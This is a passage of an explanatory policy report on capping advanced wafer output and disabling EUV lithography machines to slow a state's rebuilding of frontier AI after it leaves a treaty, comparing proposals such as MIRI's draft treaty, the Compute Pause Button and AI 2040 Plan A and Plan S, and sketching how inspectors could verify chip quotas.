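# Limiting Advanced Chip Production and EUV Lithography Machines to Slow the Rebuilding of Frontier AI

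## What are leading-edge chips, and why would an AI agreement limit them?

Leading-edge chips are integrated circuits made with the newest generations of manufacturing process, defined here as those that chipmakers market as 7 nanometres (nm) or below. Smartphones, laptops and servers run on them. They also include AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, requires very large numbers of accelerators, so some proposals for an international agreement to halt or slow it include limits on chipmaking. The limits are meant to slow rebuilding by a state that joins the agreement and later leaves, so that other states have time to notice and respond. They range from capping the output of advanced wafers to idling or scrapping the machines that print the finest patterns. The maker of those machines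 might also be able to switch them off remotely.

### From blank wafer to data centre

*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes how chips are made. Engineers at a design firm such as Nvidia spend a year or longer turning a list of requirements into a physical layout for one process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are still named after lengths, such as 5 nm or 3 nm, but these lengths no longer match any dimension on the chip. A smaller number only means that more transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing, fit on each square millimetre.

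Most chip design firms do not own factories. They send their layouts to a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. The fab usually belongs to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. A wafer is a polished disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across. Each blank wafer that enters production counts as one wafer start, and the industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month.

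The fab builds the chip in layers, repeating much the same cycle for each. It deposits a thin film of material on the wafer and coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects ultraviolet light onto the resist using a photomask, which carries the layer's pattern like a stencil. A developer washes away the resist that the light has softened. Etching then removes the film where the resist is gone, and the fab strips off the remaining resist. Between these steps, other tools polish the surface flat and implant atoms that change the silicon's electrical behaviour. The first layers form the transistors, and the later ones form the metal wiring between them. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and contamination or a faulty tool at any of them can spoil part of it.

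The finished wafer typically goes to a different plant, which cuts it into rectangular dies and tests them. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it varies between companies even on nominally the same node. Samsung's first 3 nm process reportedly yielded 10 to 20 percent after its launch in 2022, while TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, reportedly began at 60 to 80 percent a few months later. According to *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates the supply of accelerator parts, yields at advanced nodes typically lie between 50 and 85 percent and fall as the die gets larger. Accelerator dies are large, so a wafer gives only dozens of usable ones.

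A processor die also needs memory that can keep up with it. Memory makers supply this by stacking memory dies on top of one another, which lets the processor read and write data faster, and they sell the stacks as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, and its newer B300 carries 288. Advanced packaging is the step that joins processor dies and HBM into one accelerator, by mounting them side by side on an interposer, a base layer whose wiring connects them. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), goes into virtually all high-end accelerators. When a package fails, the good processor die and the memory inside it go to scrap as well, so Epoch AI counts both kinds of loss when it works back from accelerators to wafers. For an accelerator with a single processor die the sum is:

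wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

A hypothetical accelerator design with 60 dies per wafer, a die yield of 70 percent and a packaging yield of 97 percent would produce about 41 accelerators per wafer. If the die yield were half that, each wafer would produce about 20, so the fab would need twice as many wafers, and twice the machine time, for the same computing power.

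After packaging, a manufacturer mounts the chip on a board, and a server maker typically puts four to eight of these boards in one server, along with an ordinary processor, networking and cooling. The servers go into racks in a data centre. Epoch AI assumes that the logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before it ships. At any moment, therefore, some chips are only partly finished.

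### What EUV light changes

The wavelength of the light used in lithography limits how fine a pattern can be, because light spreads around anything smaller than its wavelength and blurs the detail. Older immersion deep-ultraviolet (immersion DUV) machines use 193 nm light and pass it through a layer of water that sharpens the focus. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which has a wavelength roughly 14 times shorter, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*.

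Such light is hard to produce and to steer. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) explains that one laser pulse inside the machine flattens a falling droplet of tin, and a second turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit the right wavelength. Almost all solid materials absorb this light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors instead of lenses. The machine is about the size of a double-decker bus and has more than a hundred thousand components. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the price of a standard machine at 170 to 200 million euros.

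A fab without EUV can still print patterns finer than one DUV exposure allows by dividing a layer among several masks and printing them in turn. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) treats this division as a graph theory problem. Each feature in the layer is a point, and a line joins any two points whose features are too close together for a single exposure. The points are then coloured so that no joined pair shares a colour. Each colour is one mask, so the smallest number of colours that works, the graph's chromatic number, is the number of exposures the layer needs. Three features that are all too close to one another need three masks. EUV shortens the distance at which features begin to interfere, from about 45 nm to about 27 nm in that paper's figures, which removes many of the lines and reduces the number of masks needed.

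Fabs can use another method for regular parallel lines. They print a set of lines, grow thin spacers along both sides of each, and remove the originals, which leaves two lines where there was one. A second round gives four. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026) gives a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of about 20 nm for immersion DUV with this quadruple patterning. A single exposure reaches about 26 nm on a standard EUV machine and about 16 nm on the newest type, High-NA EUV. By these figures, fine lines don't require EUV, and the older DUV machines can achieve a slightly smaller pitch than a single standard EUV exposure.

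Making leading-edge chips without EUV requires repeated patterning. At the 7 nm node, one EUV exposure can replace three or four patterning cycles, according to Works in Progress, and a 5 nm process without EUV might need as many as a hundred separate steps. Each extra cycle occupies tools and adds days, and each new mask has to line up with the patterns already on the wafer, which gets harder as the number of masks grows. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*, a trade article from before EUV entered production, reported that multiple patterning also takes longer to develop and leaves smaller margins of error.

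Errors compound with each exposure, which lowers the yield, or share of working dies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every exposure leaves 99.5 percent of the dies unharmed. After twenty layers, about 90 percent of the dies would work if each layer took one exposure, but only about 67 percent if each took four.

EUV can still be the more expensive option. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* rates the relative cost of immersion with quadruple patterning as medium and that of EUV as high. EUV is worth the expense where it replaces several cycles at once and where the dies it saves are valuable. Chipmakers seem to find this increasingly true for memory as well as processors. Tom's Hardware quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, on memory customers moving more layers from multi-patterned DUV to single-exposure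 EUV. A state that lost its EUV machines would therefore produce advanced chips more slowly and at higher cost, with fewer good dies per wafer, and how far it could get on DUV alone would depend on its engineering and money.

### How few companies make the parts

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. In Epoch AI's model for 2024 and 2025, TSMC has about 90 percent (range 85 to 95 percent) of the world's capacity for logic chips at 5 nm and below.

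Other published shares for TSMC are lower because they measure a wider market. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives it 72.5 percent of foundry revenue across all nodes in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung at 5.9 percent and China's SMIC at 5.4 percent. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm IDC, expects 44 percent for 2026 in a market that also includes companies that manufacture their own designs. The narrower share, for advanced nodes, is the relevant one for an agreement on frontier AI because accelerators are made on those nodes. Processes at 7 nm and below also brought in 79 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Park (2026) in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*.

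TSMC leads in volume, but Intel and Samsung also make chips at the newest node. Both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). An agreement that covered only TSMC would leave out two companies that can already make such chips.

Three firms make almost all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter was 8.7 billion dollars, against 7.6 billion for SK hynix.

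Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four leading American designers of accelerators (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used roughly 90 percent of the world's HBM by value and 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10 percent of its advanced logic capacity. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four together. The AI share of logic has probably risen since then, because according to TrendForce, demand for AI processors kept TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. Even so, a limit on advanced wafers would affect many chips that have nothing to do with AI, whereas HBM and advanced packaging go mostly into accelerators.

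The main reason people think chip production could be policed is that it is so concentrated. In *How to Catch a GPU*, an enforcement study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that there are few enough fabs, packaging plants, HBM producers and tool suppliers to monitor or, in the worst case, halt. They also consider a secret fab for frontier accelerators infeasible today, given the size and complexity of such a plant. But concentration also means that a few states host nearly all of the world's capacity, and any of them that left an agreement would still have its fabs.

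### Stock, flow and rebuild time

A state that leaves an agreement can use the accelerators it already holds, and it can make or buy new ones. The accelerators that already exist are the chip stock. The number newly made each year is the chip flow. Rebuild time is the time from a decision to leave until the state again has the computing power for frontier AI. Roughly, for a state whose stock falls short of what it needs:

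rebuild time ≈ restart delay + (accelerators needed − accelerators in stock) ÷ yearly flow

The restart delay is the wait until the first new accelerators arrive, and the flow is the part of new production that the state can get. If the stock is large enough, the formula does not apply, because the state needs no new chips and its rebuild time is the time it takes to get the old ones running again.

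Limits on fabs reduce the flow of new chips but do not affect accelerators already installed or in storage. While an agreement holds, a cap on wafer production slows the growth of the total stock, but a state that leaves can lift its own cap at once if the fab and its tools are intact. Taking lithography machines out of service is meant to make restarting production take longer and to keep output low afterwards.

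Existing chips therefore need their own controls. Koopmanschap and Barten, who count about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide, treat tracking new chips into monitored facilities and finding existing ones as separate tasks. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, also treats ending new production and monitoring existing chips separately. The website is the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

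Accelerators typically remain useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep producing for many. For this reason, the draft treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. They presume approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of the equipment. The greatest concern they raise is that a country could join, build up a chip supply chain under the treaty and then withdraw. The longer an agreement lasts, the more of the original stock of chips wears out or falls behind, and the more a departing state would depend on new production.

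Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they reduce the number of accelerators needed for a given capability. A state whose stock was too small when the agreement began could come to have enough without any new chips, and limits on fabs would then not delay its rebuilding at all.

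## Which limits on chipmaking have been proposed, and by whom?

Most proposals for an international AI agreement would have inspectors track chip production but not restrict it. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track new chips and only two would cap chip production. A few research groups and individual writers propose stricter limits, and the strictest would have governments destroy fabs, EUV machines and the equipment used to build EUV machines.

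An earlier essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, argued that states could delay brain emulation, the running of a human brain's workings as software, by regulating chip fabs worldwide. It reasoned that emulation would need enormous computing power, and that cutting-edge fabs are expensive, few in number and vulnerable to state action.

### Monitored production with a cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty in November 2025 that would let chip production continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations.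 Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility, and inspectors would track new AI chips from the fab onwards.

The draft is stricter on chipmaking equipment because any sale of tools for making AI chips, even between two companies in the same country, would need the consensus of an Executive Council. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so either government could stop a Chinese toolmaker from supplying a Chinese fab, or ASML from supplying Intel. The Council would decide by assessing the risk that the buyer's country would divert the tools or withdraw from the agreement.

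A separate paragraph leaves equipment for other advanced chips unrestricted between members. This could be a serious gap, because the same EUV machine can print both phone processors and AI accelerators. A country could equip a fab for phone chips while it was a member and convert it after leaving. The draft leaves the detailed description of hardware to an annex, so the rule would work as intended only if the annex counted EUV machines as AI equipment regardless of what the buyer planned to make.

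Koopmanschap and Barten list MIRI's draft treaty as one of the two proposals with production caps, but the draft makes a cap optional. Under paragraph 7 of Article VI, the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". Until it did, members could make as many chips as they liked under monitoring. The limits would be meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips that would help it develop superintelligence sooner after withdrawing, while leaving room for replacing old chips and for modest growth in approved uses.

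Article VIII also classes research on better ways to make AI chips, and on faster or more efficient chip designs, as restricted research, which the treaty's technical body could either ban or allow under supervision. Fabs could keep running their current processes, but the next generation would arrive late or not at all. This would support any cap on the number of chips, which would be much less effective if each new chip did several times the work of an old one.

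The other proposal with a cap makes it a standing rule. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop large training runs. Most of the group are independent researchers, one belongs to the campaign organisation PauseAI, and Koopmanschap also co-wrote the later survey. Their plan, from June 2025, has four steps:

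1. Authorities define which chips count as high-performance AI chips, for example by memory bandwidth or by results on standard tests.
2. Countries or blocs agree on production quotas and divide them among their manufacturers.
3. Each manufacturer needs a licence to produce above a set level. One that exceeds its quota or falsifies its data could face fines, lose the licence or lose access to lithography tools.
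4. Chipmakers record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and national and international inspectors compare the records with what the factory makes and ships.

The group takes its model partly from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on expected legitimate need. It also cites OPEC, whose members coordinate oil output, and a 1933 American law that paid farmers to grow less. The drug quotas are the closest match for the licensing step, but they work because one government has legal power over every manufacturer. International chip quotas would depend on each government enforcing them against its own companies. The group's examples of quota-setting countries and blocs are the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The list omits China, although an agreement without it would do little to restrain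 the United States' main rival.

The two caps also have different purposes. MIRI's cap is meant to keep a state that leaves the agreement from having too many chips, which is the concern behind rebuild time. Al Ramiah and colleagues mainly want to slow the growth of computing power while an agreement lasts, so that regulators have time to develop safety tests and other controls. They set no figure for their cap, and their proposal would let governments raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

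### A halt to production

MIRI's draft treaty names a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback, in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A ban would leave no new AI chips to divert, but none for permitted uses either. Inspectors would still have to check that fabs had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

Three of the treaty's four authors had already described a production halt as a plan in its own right in July 2025. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list five measures aimed at chip manufacturing and rate how ready the technology for each one is:

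| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Watching for the construction of new fabs | High |
| Verifiably shutting down fabs | High |
| Restricting equipment and materials, such as EUV machines and wafers | Medium |
| Inspecting working fabs, for example to enforce a maximum number of chips | Medium |
| Checking that new chips contain built-in mechanisms for enforcing rules | Low |

"High" means that there is no technological hurdle. By these ratings, confirming that a fab has closed is easier than confirming that a working fab is keeping to a cap. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a shutdown from outside, but checking a cap requires someone to count what leaves the building.

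This is one of the main reasons Barnett and colleagues give for their "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in producing new AI chips. Rival states could each verify for themselves that cutting-edge production had stopped, without judging how any particular chip was being used. The other reason is that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. The paper cites forecasts that AI computing power would grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so a moratorium would be more effective the earlier it began. A year and a half of production since then has weakened that argument.

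The paper also suggests that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or on research into algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with the later draft treaty, in which Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over four years of better algorithms would make up for preventing a hundredfold increase in chips. After ten years, the same chips could do what would once have taken about 59,000 times as many. The treaty therefore restricts research and requires members to locate existing chips, and these additions seem necessary for a delay of decades.

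### Growth under monitoring, or a shutdown

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a more recent plan, would limit chipmaking less than any of these. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation in the form of a year-by-year scenario. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo's colleague Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was for development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

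Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed co-author, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would tell designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, to ship only to licensed customers, and send auditors to the factories to check. They would also trace existing chips, and the project expects them to find 98.5 percent. Almost all chips, old and new, would end up in data centres that the other side could inspect. Consumer devices would stay largely outside the system. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that combining hundreds of small chips to match one H100 is uneconomic, because communication delays and limited memory make them much less useful than their raw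 speed suggests.

These rules control where AI chips go but don't limit how many are made. The scenario's economy depends on chip production growing. Each citizen receives a dividend tied to computing power, and the dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 as production expands. Plan A would instead slow the improvement of algorithms, through regulation and by requiring developers to publish their ideas.

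The project favours letting AI advance under monitoring over freezing it, mainly because agreements tend to break down. Astral Codex Ten points to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and to New START, the American-Russian arms treaty, which the parties let expire in 2026 after its suspension in 2023. Another reason is that 1.5 percent of chips might stay hidden. The project calculates that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, by which time the two countries should have achieved what they want from the deal.

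If Plan A broke down, however, each side would probably have more accelerators than at the start and its fabs would still be running, so a state that left would have little to rebuild. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the related objection that a threat to destroy data centres if the deal collapsed would have to cover the fabs too.

The same publication contains a shorter scenario, Plan S, in which the two countries halt frontier AI development worldwide by 2030. Data centres would keep running existing models under joint inspection, but large training runs and research on better algorithms would end. A state that quit Plan S would therefore have older models and less knowledge than one that quit Plan A. Plan S still relies on monitoring chip use and does not dismantle the fabs. The main argument against it is again that the agreement would eventually collapse and the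 race would resume. The AI Futures Project nevertheless takes Plan S seriously, and conceded in a reply to readers that it might even be better than Plan A.

A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce the scenario, prefers either Plan S or a variant called "Plan A*". Plan A* would keep much of Plan A but rely mainly on restricting computing power. Governments would limit the supply of chips instead of building many new data centres, and accept that algorithms would keep improving, only more slowly. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the staff member estimates that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances, but does not explain the range. In another reply, Plan A* is counted among about five plans that can compete with the published one.

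The estimate's plausibility depends on how much computing power researchers need to improve algorithms. One reader of the announcement estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a shortage of chips would also slow research, and the threefold yearly gain in MIRI's treaty would not continue under a strict limit. If researchers can find large improvements on modest hardware, the delay would be much shorter. Past progress has also been uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could shorten the delay considerably and with little warning.

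### Destroying the supply chain

Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's treaty, considered going further by having states decommission existing chips and the supply chain that makes them. They write that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, and that others would find it much easier to intervene. They still prefer to keep the chips and the supply chain, because they think good verification, backed by the will to enforce it, would probably be enough, and the extra time is not clearly worth the loss of every AI chip.

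In April 2026, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger published *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a post that calls for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. He presents this as an alternative to a world where governments watch everything people do with computers, or one where terrorists can use AI to make biological weapons. Under his proposal, governments would buy out the companies and pay people who hand in unregistered chips. They might also have to monitor former industry employees to prevent anyone from starting again in secret. Krueger warns that the measure becomes less effective as chipmaking knowledge spreads and more chips go into use.

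According to the post, consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. But it leaves open which fabs would have to close, and AI accelerators share their most advanced production lines with phone and laptop processors. It also describes TSMC as the only real producer of the most advanced chips, with Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind, although both companies already make chips at the newest node.

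The most detailed version of the idea comes from a reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement. Under this proposal, China and the allies of the United States would:

- destroy a large share of existing AI chips;
- destroy the fabs and the most advanced EUV machines;
- destroy the equipment needed to build EUV machines;
- break up the teams at the companies involved, so that their shared knowledge is lost.

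The last two steps are included because a state that had lost only its fabs could order new machines from ASML and hire experienced engineers to run them. The reader estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI again, even if every country tried to restart at full speed. Like the figure for Plan A*, this is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. Governments could use those years to revive the agreement. Another reader would also retire the older DUV machines, and expects that to push new computer hardware back to roughly the level of 2005. This would affect almost everything that contains a modern chip.

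Part of the case for destruction is that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. Chips, fabs and EUV machines are much easier to find and count. The first reader imagines an American regulator with 200 staff trying to judge whether a new training method from India has made models more dangerous, while companies elsewhere are already copying it. The reader thinks regulation in that situation could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two.

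The AI Futures Project was fairly sympathetic to the proposal. It called it a variant of Plan S that is plausibly as good as Plan A or better, and said that governments willing to adopt Plan A might well be willing to adopt this too. Its main worry was hidden chips. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 accelerators would give a country little advantage, because the monitored data centres would contain vastly more. In a world that had destroyed its chips, the same project might be the most powerful one. If its researchers made their algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient over a decade, it could come within a few years of automating AI research while everyone else was still negotiating. A project of that size is not far-fetched by the group's own figures, since 1.5 percent of about 20 million chips is 300,000.

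The reader replied that countries that had just blown up their own EUV machines would probably fear AI too much to try to cheat, and that espionage would have a better than 70 percent chance of exposing a secret project, which other states would then bomb. The reader also argued that accelerators tend to fail after about five years of use, and that a hidden project would have nowhere to buy replacements. If that lifetime is right, this is probably the strongest point, because a secret cluster would be badly depleted long before the decade was over. A careful owner could make the chips last longer by keeping some in storage, but would then have fewer to use at any one time.

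Another commenter called the proposal better than doing nothing but questioned what the world would gain from the extra years. Under Plan A, researchers would use increasingly capable AI to work on safety throughout the agreement. If the supply chain were dismantled, they would have no such help and might be little better prepared if the race later resumed. The proposer answered that a pause could last a very long time and that the world might become more peaceful and democratic in the meantime. Destroying the supply chain therefore looks more attractive to people who expect an agreement to last for decades, or who doubt that AI can help make itself safe.

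The reader first guessed that dismantling would cause a financial loss at most twice as large as Plan A's, since stock markets would fall under either plan. After an objection that a century without AI-driven growth is far worse than a decade without it, the reader raised the estimate to an initial crash two to three times as large.

### Where governments stand

All of these proposals come from outside government. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but neither they nor any other government seems to have publicly proposed capping or closing its own fabs if a rival does the same.

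Governments have limited chipmaking mainly by denying equipment to others. American export controls on AI chips and advanced manufacturing equipment cover dozens of countries, and during the Cold War the Western allies restricted sales of semiconductors to the communist states. MIRI's treaty cites both as precedents. Both show that states can restrict the trade in chipmaking tools, but the restricting side kept its own factories running. A closer precedent for mutual limits is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other's former missile plants for thirteen years. Inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles as they left. Chips are harder to check this way because their appearance reveals little about what they can do. Scher and colleagues propose that governments start with transparency and confidence-building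 measures and move on to the full agreement only as political support grows.

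## How would a cap on advanced wafer output work?

Under a cap on chip output, a government would declare how much its fabs can make, keep production below an agreed number and let inspectors check. The cap could apply to blank wafers, finished accelerators or several stages in between. The choice matters because AI accelerators use only a small share of the world's advanced wafers but most of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging.

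### What to count

| Unit | What a cap on it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All wafer starts at a node | Every chip made on that node, whatever its label | AI chips made on other nodes, and AI chips that displace phone and laptop chips |
| Wafers carrying AI dies | AI processors, without restricting other chips | Dies that fall just outside the definition, and extra chips from better yields |
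| HBM stacks | The memory in nearly all high-end accelerators | Accelerators that use other memory |
| Packaged accelerators | The finished product | Unpackaged dies and memory in storage, and growth in the size of each accelerator |
| Total computing power shipped | Growth from better designs as well as larger numbers | Chips that can run faster than their makers declare |

A cap on all wafer starts is the easiest to check, since inspectors would only have to count wafers without identifying the chips on them. But negotiators would have to choose carefully which process nodes the cap covers. A cap on 5 nm and below would not cover Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that SMIC makes that chip on a process of roughly 7 nm.

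If the cap applied only to wafers carrying AI dies, it would restrict AI from the start and spare other products. A fab could still get more working dies from its quota by improving its process. Raising the yield from 70 to 85 percent would give about a fifth more.

A cap on HBM or advanced packaging would not need an elaborate definition of an AI chip, because almost all HBM and advanced packaging goes into AI hardware. An HBM cap would work better if it were measured in gigabytes rather than stacks, because memory makers can fit more memory into each stack. Designers could also try to avoid the cap by building accelerators around ordinary memory, but these would probably be considerably slower.

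Counting packaged accelerators comes closer to what an agreement is meant to limit, but it leaves out parts in storage. A state that left the agreement with a stockpile of dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could ship its first accelerators in about eight weeks, and more as fast as its packaging lines allowed. Large stocks of parts are normal in this industry. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of partly finished goods in January 2026, valued at manufacturing cost.

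A simple count also treats an accelerator with one processor die the same as one with two. A cap on total computing power avoids this, for example by converting every chip into the number of H100s that would do the same work. Inspectors would then have to establish how fast each chip can run, because a manufacturer could sell a chip with some circuits switched off, declare the lower speed and switch the circuits on later.

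### How many wafers a million accelerators need

A standard approximation gives the number of dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer, where A is the area of one die in square millimetres:

dies per wafer ≈ (π × 150²) ÷ A − (π × 300) ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a die of 814 square millimetres, the size of the H100's processor, the result is about 63. At an illustrative yield of 70 percent, 44 of those dies work. With two dies per accelerator, as in Nvidia's more recent designs, each wafer would supply 22 accelerators. Making a million accelerators a year would take about 45,500 wafers, or 3,800 a month. If 3 percent of the accelerators were lost in packaging, the monthly requirement would rise to 3,900 wafers.

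Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs produced about 445,000 wafers at 3 nm and 640,000 at 5 nm in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 360,000 a month. A million accelerators would take about 1 percent of that.

A cap on all advanced wafers would have to be very low before it affected AI. Epoch AI puts the four leading American designers' share of output at 10 to 12 percent, which comes to around 36,000 to 43,000 wafers a month at the late-2025 rate. If governments halved total output, 180,000 wafers a month would remain, and AI companies could probably get all they needed by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. The cap would force AI companies to cut back only once it fell to about a tenth of current output, and civilian users would bear most of the burden until then. To hold production at a million accelerators a year with such a cap, governments would have to cut output by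 99 percent.

They could instead reserve most of the wafers for civilian chips, but that would amount to a separate cap on AI wafers, and inspectors would again have to distinguish AI wafers from civilian ones. The AI share should rise as designs such as Nvidia's Rubin move to 3 nm, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so a general cap would affect AI somewhat sooner than the 2025 figures suggest.

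The same million accelerators would take up much more of the world's packaging capacity. Suppose each has eight HBM stacks beside its two dies, and each stack measures 11 by 11 mm, as Epoch AI's model assumes. The stacks and dies together cover about 2,600 square millimetres, and the formula gives 14 packages per packaging wafer. Making a million accelerators a year would take about 6,000 of these wafers a month, or 8 to 9 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. The four designers already used about 84 percent of that capacity in the fourth quarter, so almost any cut in packaging capacity would reduce the supply of accelerators.

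Packaging capacity can grow quickly. TSMC's rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. A packaging cap could therefore restrict production tightly during an agreement but add little to the time a state would need to rebuild after leaving.

### Checking the numbers

Verification would begin with declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a system in which states report the location and identity number of every advanced AI chip and of the machines that make them. Inspectors would compare each building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. They would also calculate how much the declared machines could produce. To use invented figures, a lithography machine that exposes 150 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day could handle 4,500 wafers a month if each wafer passes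 through it 20 times. That is more than the million accelerators need, so even one undeclared machine could matter if the fab had enough of the other tools to keep up with it.

Inspectors and cameras could also help verify the cap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspections in which inspectors tour the plant, draw up a detailed plan, and then examine the plant and its records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add employee interviews and inventory audits. They thought governments could have all this ready in less than a year. Barnett and colleagues were more cautious and rated the readiness of such inspections as only medium.

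The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) monitoring of nuclear sites is a precedent for monitoring on this scale. The agency runs more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. It covers more than 700 declared facilities, whereas there are only dozens of advanced chip fabs.

Inspectors could then use the records kept by the fab's own software, which tracks each batch of wafers through every step and logs the photomasks used. A fab can't print a die without that die's masks, so inspectors could tell how many wafers of each design the fab had started from a list of its mask sets and the number of wafers exposed with each. They could also seal the masks for an AI chip once the fab had used up its quota.

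A dishonest company could falsify these records, so inspectors would need their own measurements. Baker suggests putting instruments on the chipmaking machines or on their power supply. If the instruments registered 90,000 exposures in a month and the wafer records accounted for only 80,000, the company would have to explain the other 10,000. Some of the gap might be legitimate, because fabs also run test wafers and redo faulty layers.

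Purchases of materials offer another check. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. This concern matters less for a cap on all wafers, since every wafer start uses a blank wafer, whatever the fab prints on it. Electricity use is a much cruder guide, because normal variation in a large plant's power use would probably hide a few hundred extra wafers a month.

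The last count takes place at packaging, where the number of good dies arriving should match the number that left the fab. The weak point is yield, which a company could understate. If the true yield is 70 percent, 19 of the 63 dies on each wafer fail. A company that claimed 60 percent could record about six good dies per wafer as scrap and keep them. At 3,800 wafers a month, that would be enough for roughly 140,000 accelerators a year.

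Inspectors would therefore have to watch the tests and see the failed dies destroyed. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a broken AI chip similarly counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Hidden dies would also need HBM and packaging to be usable, so separate counts at those plants would give inspectors another chance to detect them.

### Telling an AI die from a phone die

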